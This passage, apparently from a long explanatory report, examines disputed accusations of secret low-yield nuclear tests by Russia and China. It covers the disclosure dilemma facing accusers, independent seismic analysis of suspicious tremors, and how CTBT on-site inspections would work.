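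Most of the aims on Weitz's list would require tests of hundreds of tonnes or more, far above the roughly five tons he gives for June 2020. Whether China could have pursued them that day depends on the decoupling factor, which is unknown, so that factor matters to the policy argument as well as the technical one.

A false charge does the most harm when it leads to new tests. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would follow the United States if it resumed full tests, and that this would let them catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than half of the 2,000 or so nuclear explosions since 1945, and China only 45, so China would have much more to learn from another round. Yeaw counters that other countries are already testing, so American restraint only gives them a lead.

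The weak point in Yeaw's answer is that secret tests have to stay small, and the National Research Council thought a new kind of strategic warhead would require larger ones. Even if both states have cheated at low yields, the moratorium still prevents the tests they would learn the most from. Resuming American tests would therefore be a poor response, although Yeaw is right that supporters of the ban cannot show that everyone obeys it.

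### What governments did with the charges

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, only days after press reports of possible new tests at Novaya Zemlya. Ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents did not have to prove that Russia had tested, because a dispute that nobody could settle was itself a reason to doubt that the treaty could be verified. Suspicions about Russia were only part of the reason for the defeat, since opponents also doubted that American scientists could keep old warheads reliable without test explosions.

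Supporters see the same uncertainty as a reason to bring the treaty into force. Kimball attributes the uncertainty partly to the lack of on-site inspections, which can't take place until then. Critics and supporters of the treaty can both treat each unresolved accusation as support for their position, which is partly why these disputes have changed so few minds.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, it wanted the same legal status as the United States, which had announced during Trump's first term that it would not seek to ratify. The American charge of 2019 was not the stated reason. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia promised at the time not to test as long as the United States didn't. Russia also kept its part of the monitoring network. Floyd told Chernenko that the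 last of Russia's 32 facilities had gone into service three years earlier and that Russian stations were still sending data to Vienna.

In October 2025, just before meeting President Xi in South Korea, Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that the order went to the wrong department, because the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear testing. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't clear this up. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing.

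The phrase "equal basis" makes American policy depend on what the other two states are doing, so the disputed charges now matter more. If the United States matches tests that never happened, it will be the first of the three to break the moratorium. Yeaw said the president would decide how far reciprocal testing should go. On 24 March 2026, DiNanno told senators that officials were still working out how to carry out the order and that any tests would be underground.

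Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that there had been no known American nuclear test by early October 2026. In Nevada, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons programme, had just set off 16 tons of conventional explosive in a cavity, the second in a series of experiments meant to imitate the alleged Chinese test and try out ways of detecting one. American officials were also drafting a proposal for verifying that nobody carries out low-yield tests, and had talked informally with China about visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to one source, China had raised the idea of visits first. Some former American officials suspected that China only wanted to create a good mood before a summit.

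Other governments and the United Nations continued to warn against new tests. In August, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that resuming tests could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race, the Associated Press reported. In November, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Kommersant that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would have to respond proportionately if the United States or anyone else tested.

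Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) includes a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention nuclear testing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

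## Why do governments accuse others without publishing their evidence?

Many of these disagreements would be easier to settle if accusers published all their evidence. The United States released no data when it accused Russia in 2019. In 2026 it published the time, size and recording station of the Chinese event, but not any other intelligence it may hold. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government is holding back because its evidence is weak or because the evidence is strong and publishing it would compromise the source.

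### What publication gives away

In October 1962 the Kennedy administration published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The pictures won the president support at home and showed that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, but they also showed Soviet officials what American cameras could photograph. A CIA memorandum of March 1963 included the complaint that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and the agency's director circulated an assessment that the publicity had damaged American intelligence collection.

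The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson use this episode to explain what they call the disclosure dilemma. They set out the idea in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article in the American Journal of Political Science, and extended it to war crimes, trade and investment in their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*.

When a state secretly learns that another has broken a rule, publishing the proof can persuade other governments to help punish the violator and can deter others from doing the same. But the proof usually shows how the state obtained it, and the accused can then change its telephones, move its work underground or arrest the informant. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders went back and destroyed the graves.

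A government faces a dilemma over publishing its evidence only if publication would both help and harm it. If the accused state already knows about the detection method, or cannot evade it, publication does little harm. That probably helps explain what Christopher Yeaw disclosed about June 2020. China very likely already knew that a seismic station in Kazakhstan monitors Lop Nur for explosions, whereas it would have learned from a published intercept which line to stop using. The need to protect methods can therefore justify withholding an intercept, but it is a poor reason to withhold a calculation based on a known station's recording.

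As a compromise, a government can publish its conclusion and leave out the source. Intelligence officers call this scrubbing, and Carnegie and Carson see two problems with it. Officials often remove the details that others need to check the claim or investigate further. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that cannot see the source may reasonably suspect manipulation. The 2019 charge against Russia had both problems. It gave no date or place that a seismologist could look up, and it came from an administration that critics thought wanted to leave the test ban.

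Governments may also keep quiet about violations to protect the rule being broken. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by making cheating look common and each violation look more threatening to other states. The testing moratorium is vulnerable to this, since President Trump justified his order to resume testing by what other countries were supposedly doing. But this effect also gives an official who wants to end the moratorium a reason to publicise the charge.

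### Briefing allies: the Russian missile

A government can choose to show its evidence only to friendly states, but Carnegie and Carson argue that the states it trusts with raw intelligence are rarely the ones it needs to persuade. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with its secrets but need the support of Ghana and Estonia to win a vote in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

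Private briefings helped the United States in its dispute with Russia over a cruise missile called the 9M729. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and in 2014 they publicly accused it of testing a banned missile, which they did not name. *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2014) reported that talks in Moscow that September did not "assuage" American concerns. A meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2016 also made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

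The details came out slowly. In March 2017 a senior American officer said that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, confirming press reports from two months earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* attributes the lack of public information to the wish to protect sources and methods. That November, Christopher Ford of the National Security Council gave the missile's Russian name, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

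Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, did not explain how the violation worked until 30 November 2018. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher and then from a mobile one, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*. Combining the two kinds of test gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) pointed out that Russia had technically never flown it from a mobile launcher to a banned distance. The charge therefore depended on proving that both launchers had fired exactly the same missile. The article presumed that this took advanced methods, such as intercepting telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

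A state that learns others are reading its telemetry can encrypt it or stop sending it, so the American caution in 2014 makes sense. By 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile and probably had fewer test flights left to hide, so disclosure may have put less intelligence at risk than it would have in 2014.

Coats announced that week that he would brief NATO defence and intelligence officials in Brussels, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers concluded that the missile violated the treaty, and the United States declared Russia in "material breach". Russia kept denying the charge, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said it had seen no definitive evidence. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range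 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

The briefings persuaded the allies, which mattered because the missile threatened Europe more than America, but did little to convince anyone who wasn't briefed. NATO members depend on the United States for protection, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a neutral state's would have been.

### Giving secrets to an international body

Carnegie and Carson favour giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret. Its staff would receive the raw intelligence under strict access rules, check it against other sources, and publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. This works only if the staff can prevent leaks and have a reputation for technical, impartial judgement.

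To test the theory, they collected new data on intelligence that states had given to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is what the theory most directly predicts. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reforms, even though the study controls for other influences. The researchers say the end of the Cold War made the reforms possible, but it also changed many states' reasons for wanting or giving up nuclear weapons.

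The mechanism is easier to see in individual cases. The United States at first refused to give the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect such material, including more closed hearings, American officials shared evidence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

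An organisation with inspectors can also turn a tip into evidence of its own. In 2008 American officials said that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed the year before, had been a secret nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited the site that June, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples they took. Syria refused them access to three other places. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, so nobody had to rely on the American account alone. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, calls this a natural division of labour, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work and international bodies have the legitimacy to inspect.

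The arrangement has drawbacks. States choose what to share, and they have little reason to share evidence against themselves or their friends, so the organisation sees more of some countries' violations than of others'. Secrets can also leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for computer espionage to get into his organisation's systems, though the organisation still kept the material from everyone else. Giving the organisation its own spies would make it less dependent on the states that share intelligence, but governments fear that it would spy on them.

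The main obstacle to independent review of secret evidence about nuclear tests is the CTBTO's mandate. American officials could brief its experts in private, but the organisation could not publish the conclusion that would make the briefing useful, because the treaty leaves the verdict to the member states.

### Confidence levels, late releases and open data

Officials can publish a conclusion and say how sure they are of it. This is better than a bare assertion because other governments learn how much room for error the analysts saw. But readers also need to know how often such judgments turn out to be right. Weather forecasters earn trust because everyone sees whether it rained. Suspected tests seldom get such a check, and when the Kara Sea tremor did, the CIA had to withdraw a charge it had made with very high confidence. Officials can also drop their caveats, as the DIA did when it removed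 the word "probably" from its charge against Russia after two weeks.

A government can also wait until exposing the source no longer matters and then release part of the file. The declassified papers on the Vela flash have helped historians, but they came out decades too late to affect policy and without the Navy's acoustic report. The delay was shorter with China. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood) cites a former senior American official who said the government had declassified information about the alleged June 2020 test before announcing it.

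Even that delay ruled out one kind of check, because xenon-133 decays within weeks. By 2026, no laboratory could have found any from an explosion in 2020. If the United States had named the date within a week or two, other countries could have examined fresh air samples knowing where and when the explosion was supposed to have happened. Seismic records and satellite pictures last much longer, so outsiders could still study them in 2026.

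An accuser can point others to open data without revealing anything it wants to hide. Once Yeaw had named the minute and the station, the CTBTO and NORSAR found the signals within two days. Kitov, who knew only the date, had to search whole days of records. Others can also find the accuser's mistakes this way, as they did in 1997, but the method doesn't work for tests too small to show up in public data.

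### Why the accused may not clear itself

An innocent government could in principle end the dispute by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that it may refuse in order to protect its own secrets, whereas Carnegie and Carson's theory concerns the accuser's secrets.

They model two rival states that could agree that one of them will not arm. The agreement saves both the cost of an arms race, but the state that promised not to arm may be tempted to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, it will keep its promise if

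[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors catch the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement adds, which the cheater loses if the other side finds out. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

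Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 60, k is 2 and λ is 10 percent. The expected gain from cheating is then 4, and monitors must catch at least 40 percent of attempts to deter it. If the state is more skilled and λ is 20 percent, the expected gain rises to 10 and monitors must catch every attempt. If the weapon is worth only 20 and λ is 10 percent, cheating gains nothing even if nobody is watching. People can therefore accept a test ban whose monitors would miss tests of a few kilograms only if they think such tests are nearly worthless.

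Better monitoring usually requires more access, which also reveals other things, such as where a base is weak or how an army guards its leaders. With enough access, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If monitors need more access than the inspected state can safely give, the two sides cannot make a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

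Coe and Vaynman test the theory on historical negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Verifying limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower access. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor recognised banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and a few negotiations cannot show how often the trade-off, rather than some other disagreement, prevented a deal.

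The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a higher rate would make agreements harder to keep, because a state that obeys the rules may still be punished. False alarms are a real risk in monitoring nuclear tests, as in 1997, when Russia faced a formal complaint over what was almost certainly an earthquake.

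### Iraq in 2003

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspections that could have cleared it, and Saddam Hussein had good reason to do so. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons work. The office also served as his bodyguard, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

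Senior American officials took Saddam Hussein's refusal to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt. The intelligence agencies' judgement in 2002 that Iraq was still seeking banned weapons rested almost entirely on assumption. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so analysts were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence and mistakenly treated it as a sign of concealment.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell publicly presented evidence to the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He showed satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described what informants had said. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and the investigators who searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles. Powell's audience had seen only the items that officials selected, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies could question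 the informants. To test an accusation, others need to know what evidence the accuser left out, as well as what it published, and whether another explanation fits the same material.

The mistake over Iraq made it harder for later accusers to win support. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to back a military response to a chemical attack in Syria, and admitted that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. He lost the vote, though members also had other reasons to avoid a war. The charge was much better founded than the one against Iraq, and UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that sarin, a nerve gas, had been used on a large scale.

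### Can an interested accuser be believed?

An accusation is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the accuser would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a government would announce a charge in 80 percent of cases where a test took place and 20 percent of cases where none did. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and Boris, who started at 30 percent, should raise his estimate to 63 percent. If the same government has something to gain and would announce a false charge 60 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.3 and his estimate should rise to only about 36 percent. A government with something to gain can still be right, but its accusation alone should change people's estimates less.

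A government's accusation is more credible when it goes against that government's interests, as when the Biden administration repeated the finding against Russia. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, states prefer to stay silent about their friends. The Carter administration had strong reasons not to learn that Israel had caused the Vela flash, and in 1978 it kept private clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. The public list of accused states therefore reflects American alliances as well as the behaviour of those states.

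An accuser can also take risks that a bluffer would avoid. Yeaw's claim carries more weight than Ashley's undated charge because Yeaw named a minute and a station, which allowed others to prove the claim wrong. The risk was limited, though, because an independent seismologist could have shown there was no tremor at 09:18 but could hardly have shown that such a small tremor was not nuclear.

The most useful step would be to let people with no stake in the accusation read all the evidence, including any that counts against it. The CIA's outside review of the Kara Sea tremor came close to this, but the agency chose the experts itself and one was its former deputy director, so a sceptic in Moscow might have doubted a finding that Russia had conducted a test. A panel that included specialists from countries allied with neither side would be harder to dismiss, but intelligence agencies are least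 willing to share their sources with such people.

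## What can independent scientists settle?

Scientists outside the intelligence agencies can often check an accusation of secret testing without classified data, because seismic waves and fission gases cross borders. Their findings sometimes settle the dispute among specialists, but governments and the public may take much longer to accept them.

### Four kinds of arbiter

Governments that hold the evidence have sometimes appointed panels to judge it, as after the Vela flash and the Kara Sea tremor. Such a panel can read secret files, and officials tend to accept its conclusions because they chose its members. But the government also decides what the panel may consider and how much of its report anyone else can see.

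University researchers choose their own questions, and others can repeat their calculations, as they did in the argument over North Korea in 2010. But university researchers can't make a government hand over a recording, and their papers usually take months or years to appear.

National institutes such as NORSAR can respond quickly because they run their own stations, keep decades of recordings and employ people to study suspicious events. NORSAR published its doubts about Christopher Yeaw's conclusion two days after his talk in February 2026. According to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, NORSAR put the size of the June 2020 event at 3 to 15 tonnes. That range evidently assumes an unmuffled explosion. Such institutes depend on government money, but Norway had not made the accusation and was not its target.

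The CTBTO's secretariat, its permanent staff in Vienna, has the widest network of stations and serves almost every government, but it has the least freedom to say what an event was.

### What the secretariat may say

The secretariat supplies recordings and analysis, but the member states make the final judgement on the nature of any event, under Part I, paragraph 18, of the treaty's protocol. Osugi adds that the treaty does not provide for calculating an explosion's yield.

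The treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023) also lists services that a member can request. One is national event screening, in which the data centre filters events by criteria the member chooses. Two governments could therefore receive different lists of suspicious events from the same data.

In practice, the secretariat can clear a country more easily than incriminate one. It routinely screens out events that look natural, so Robert Floyd can say that a tremor resembles earlier earthquakes. If a tremor looked like an explosion, he could publish the measurements, but the members would have to decide whether a country had broken the treaty.

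People easily read too much into such limited statements. On 6 February 2026, Floyd mentioned reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes". Osugi took the phrase as Floyd's own description of the event, although Floyd was only repeating the accusation.

Osugi also found it unclear why the CTBTO (2026) published the times and places of two events eleven days after reporting nothing consistent with a test, and suggested that it might have been in contact with American officials. But Yeaw had by then named the exact minute of the alleged test, which could also explain the publication. If the secretariat already knew of the two signals on 6 February, it could have avoided the confusion by saying that it had detected them but that they were too weak to identify.

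### The five cases compared

The last column of the table describes agreement among specialists, not governments.

| Case | Signal | Independent data sources | Raw data open? | Comparison events | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela, 1979 | Double flash | One satellite; sounds and iodine found later | Mostly not | 12 explosions recorded by the same satellite | White House panel, intelligence agencies, later academics | Low; recent papers favour a test |
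| Kara Sea, 1997 | Seismic waves | Stations in at least four countries | Mostly, but slow to collect | Soviet tests and a 1986 earthquake | CIA, its outside panel, academics, NORSAR | High that it was not nuclear; most say earthquake |
| North Korea, 2010 | Fission products | Four air-sampling stations; separate seismic records | Partly | Two announced tests for the seismic search; few for the gases | Academics | Low |
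| Russia, 2019 | None published | None | No | None | US agencies | Nothing to assess |
| China, 2020 | Two weak seismic signals | One named station | Open to governments and some institutes | Local earthquakes and much larger tests | State Department, NORSAR, academics | High on time, low on cause |

These cases suggest that open data from several stations do more to end a dispute than experts' reputations. Specialists largely agree only about the Kara Sea tremor, which many stations recorded and outsiders could study. The Vela panel included a Nobel laureate and one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, but its report didn't end the argument, partly because few people could check it.

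But several stations are not enough. In May 2010, stations in three countries detected fission products near North Korea, and opinion is still divided on whether they came from a nuclear test. The stations collected different substances on different days, so their readings did not confirm one another. In 1997, by contrast, every station recorded seismic waves from the same source, and all the arrival times had to fit one location.

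The strength of a signal also affects how many stations record it and how many earlier events it can be compared with. Sykes estimated the Kara Sea tremor at magnitude 3.25, which would make its waves about three times larger than those of the June 2020 event. At magnitude 3.5, they would have been nearly six times larger. Dengler gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest of these produced waves about 140 times larger than those of June 2020, so comparing the June 2020 event with them requires a lot of extrapolation.

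The experts' standing does matter to the government that made the charge. In 1997 the CIA publicly withdrew its suspicion only after a panel it had chosen agreed with the seismologists that the tremor was not nuclear. Five cases are also too few to establish a rule, especially since the one that was resolved had 400 metres of water above the source. In two more recent cases near suspected nuclear states or test sites, specialists had both clear signals and earlier events for comparison.

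### The Iranian tremors of October 2024

On 5 October 2024, when many people expected Israel to attack Iran, two tremors struck Iran about sixteen hours apart. The second occurred at 19:15 UTC, about 110 kilometres south-east of Tehran. In *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation*, Fernando, Maguire and colleagues (2025) traced how a rumour about it spread on Twitter/X. The earliest post they found, 11 minutes after the tremor, was accurate. Six minutes later someone suggested an Israeli strike, and 23 minutes after the tremor someone called it a nuclear test.

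A false alarm made the rumour worse. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre uses software that looks for sudden rises in online activity about earthquakes. After people in Israel began searching for news of the Iranian tremor, the software issued an alert at 19:36 for an earthquake near Tel Aviv that never happened. The centre said 15 minutes later that the alert was probably false. The alert received more than 140,000 views, but the correction received fewer than 20,000.

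Within a day, users were sharing a seismogram from Garni, in Armenia, as proof of a test. It showed a different event, close to the station, from more than six hours earlier. The recording has a clear P wave, though many of the posts claimed that it had none and that this pointed to a bomb. A missing P wave would have been evidence against an explosion.

Others misread the published depth of 10 kilometres, a default that analysts use when they cannot measure depth. Some of these people thought it too shallow for an earthquake, and others took it as a sign of a very sophisticated weapons programme. Newspapers had made a similar mistake with the depth of zero published for the Kara Sea tremor.

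Fernando and colleagues used openly available recordings of surface waves from 22 stations around the world to calculate the moment tensor, a set of six numbers that describe the forces at the source. Three measure pushing or pulling along the vertical, north–south and east–west axes. The other three measure shear, in which rock on one side slides past rock on the other. An explosion that pushes equally in all directions produces no shear.

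For the Iranian tremor, the numbers for the three axes were 1.14, −1.92 and 0.79, in units of 10²² dyne-centimetres, and the largest shear number was 4.38. This pattern fits slip on a gently sloping fault, with one block of rock riding up over another. Such faults are common in Iran because the Arabian and Eurasian plates are pushing together there. The evidence for an earthquake is the strong shear, not the near-zero sum of the three axis numbers, which follows from the standard method's assumption that overall volume doesn't change.

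The P/S ratio alone could have misled analysts. Its median across the stations was 1.17, high for a natural event. But other earthquakes in the area also had high or widely varying ratios, so the rock there probably explains the value. This is a reason for caution about the June 2020 event at Lop Nur, because strong P waves are also the main public sign that it was an explosion.

Check Your Fact's *Did Iran Conduct a Nuclear Test That Triggered An Earthquake?* (2024) called the rumour unfounded on 8 October. The next day the CTBTO (2024) published an analysis of data from more than 25 stations. It gave the tremors magnitudes of 4.0 and 4.2 and found both consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area, including a magnitude 4.2 event in August 2015 and a magnitude 4.1 event in January 2018. Fernando and colleagues found that the 2015 earthquake had a moment tensor very similar to that of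 the evening tremor.

The CTBTO's statement placed both tremors in Semnan province, but the coordinates it printed for the morning tremor lie well south of there. The CTBTO also said that all signatories would receive the data, so any government that distrusted the secretariat could repeat the analysis.

The evening tremor, at magnitude 4.2, was close to the smallest event for which the CTBTO promises an answer. In April 2026, a year and a half after the tremors, Floyd was still having to rebut the rumour. He told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, and other reporters that countries "breathed a sigh of relief when we made that known".

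### An earthquake beside the Chinese test site

The tremor of 27 February 2022 near Lop Nur was a harder case, because its location could not rule out a Chinese nuclear test. Gibbons and colleagues placed it about 25 kilometres north-west of the tunnels at the test site. They located it jointly with past Chinese tests, whose positions are well known, to help correct errors in the assumed speed of the seismic waves.

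The depth of the source was the most convincing evidence. The best signals were recorded in Central Asia and Alaska, and the moment tensor gave a depth of 20 to 25 kilometres, too deep for a bomb. Stations in Alaska also recorded depth phases, which are waves that travel up from the source and reflect off the surface on their way to the station. They arrive after the direct waves, and the delay grows with the depth of the source. The delay in Alaska was consistent with the depth from the moment tensor.

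The moment tensor also showed almost no change in volume, and 72 percent of it matched pure slip on a fault. Gibbons and colleagues concluded that the tremor was natural. They could do this analysis because the tremor, at magnitude 4.8, sent clear waves to stations thousands of kilometres away. Nobody has reported such distant recordings of the magnitude 2.75 event of June 2020, so analysts have not been able to measure its depth or moment tensor in the same way.

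### What limits independent judgement

Independent scientists still get much of their data from governments. In the North Korean case, other researchers could not check Zhang and Wen's Chinese recordings. Member states, including those that accuse one another, also fund the CTBTO. In August 2026 Rombach reported that the United States still owed its contribution for that year.

Collecting or sharing data may also carry personal risks. According to a Croatian newspaper article, *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini* (Novak, 2026), the American seismologist Youlin Chen is accused of spying in China and could be sentenced to life in prison or death. The article's headline describes his work on mysterious tests as central to the case. The accusation is unproven, but it could make other seismologists reluctant to work with Chinese colleagues.

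The smallest tests, like those Russia is accused of, may leave outsiders nothing to measure. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), one objection to the treaty in the US Congress is the lack of a robust way to detect them.

Many of the experts have also publicly taken a position on the test ban. Sykes and Richards, two of the seismologists who rejected the 1997 accusation, argued publicly that monitors could verify the treaty. Floyd's organisation exists to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, and he said on 6 February 2026 that the need for it was "more urgent now than ever". A critic may reasonably ask whether such people would be equally quick to announce a failure of the monitoring system.

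Open data reduce this problem, because anyone can measure the delay between two waves and should get nearly the same answer. It also helps to look for conclusions that go against an expert's usual position. Christopher Wright argued that nuclear explosions took place in 1979 and 2010 but doubted the accusation about June 2020. NORSAR works on verifying the test ban, but its caution over the cause of the 1997 tremor was inconvenient for the treaty's supporters.

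Specialists disagree about what caused the June 2020 tremor, and Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence". But their estimates of its size are close. The State Department, NORSAR and Wright all estimate that, if it was an unmuffled explosion, its yield was between a few tons and 15 tonnes.

Corrections often come too late, or reach too few people, to change what the public believes. The detailed rebuttal of the Vela panel's meteoroid theory appeared 38 years after the flash, and seismologists published their limits on the suspected North Korean tests two years later. In 2024 the CTBTO issued its correction in four days, but its post on Twitter/X had fewer than 5,000 views, while the most widely seen false post had more than 30,000.

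The choice of experts also affected how the press covered the Iranian rumour. Persian-language outlets interviewed local seismologists and generally described the tremor correctly, while almost all the English-language news articles that Fernando and colleagues found treated a nuclear test as possible.

Fernando and colleagues propose that earthquake agencies label a default depth as "unconstrained" and calculate moment tensors quickly for smaller events. The US Geological Survey calculates them quickly for all earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 and above, and a good regional network can allow this down to 4.5. Going lower would take up analysts' time, and rushed results from too few stations could start new rumours.

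## What evidence or inspection could settle a disputed test?

Proving that a small explosion was nuclear usually requires radioactive material, and the best place to find it is the site of the explosion. The CTBT would let international inspectors search there, but only after it enters into force. Until then, governments can arrange visits and sensors only by voluntary agreement, as American officials proposed to China in confidential talks in 2026.

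### How an inspection would run

Any party to the treaty could request an inspection. Article IV encourages it to first ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. The request can be based on IMS recordings, on a government's own technical sources such as satellites, or on both.

The 51-member Executive Council, the future organisation's governing body, would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. The accuser would have to persuade them with public recordings and whatever intelligence it chose to share. If the council found the request frivolous or abusive, it could make the accuser pay the costs and suspend its right to request inspections.

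The inspection area must be continuous, cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. That is ample for one suspected tunnel but leaves little margin for finding the source of a weak tremor. The CTBTO's two locations for the signals of June 2020 are 59 kilometres apart, so no single inspection could have covered both.

A team of up to 40 inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. The treaty's protocol sets the order of their work, roughly starting with the evidence that fades fastest. In the first 25 days they may look for surface damage, measure radiation, take samples of gas and soil, and set up seismometers to detect aftershocks. The rock around an explosion keeps settling and cracking afterward, but the aftershocks this causes become rarer roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, so there are about 30 times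 fewer on the thirtieth day than on the first.

Gas evidence lasts somewhat longer. Inspectors would look for radioactive xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. An inspection can last 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more. After the full 130 days, about one part in 30 million of the original xenon-133 would remain, along with about a thirteenth of the argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days.

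If the inspection continues past the first phase, the team may also search for an underground cavity or rubble. It can send seismic waves or radar into the ground, measure how well the rock conducts electricity, and map small changes in gravity. A cavity lasts but may be hard to find. Hiding a 220-tonne test would require a cavity about 12 metres in radius, which means removing roughly 20,000 tonnes of rock. If the cavity's centre were 300 metres down, gravity directly above it would be weaker by only about 1.5 parts in a billion, less than portable instruments can reliably measure. If the centre were 100 metres down, the difference would be nine times larger, and a careful survey might detect it.

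Drilling gives the strongest proof, because a drill can bring up fission products from the cavity itself. Caesium-137, one of the most common, has a half-life of 30 years, so it can still be detected decades after a test. But the inspectors need to know where to drill, and a majority of the test ban treaty's Executive Council has to approve.

The inspected state could also declare parts of the area off limits, up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, and negotiate what inspectors may see there. These limits make it easier for a state with military secrets to accept an inspection, but they also give a guilty state places to hide evidence.

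### The exercise in Namibia

Nobody has carried out a real inspection, so the CTBTO holds practice inspections. Its third full-scale exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region. The organisation sent about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

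Robert Floyd told Chernenko that an international group of experts wrote the scenario and planted evidence in the desert without using nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the governments that had requested the inspection. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including some from Russia. The search area was about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). At a rehearsal in Hungary two years earlier, 40 stand-in inspectors worked across 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

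The CTBTO doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The exercise could show whether a team can search such a large area in a few weeks, keep its samples secure and get along with a wary host, but not how a government would behave if it really had something to hide.

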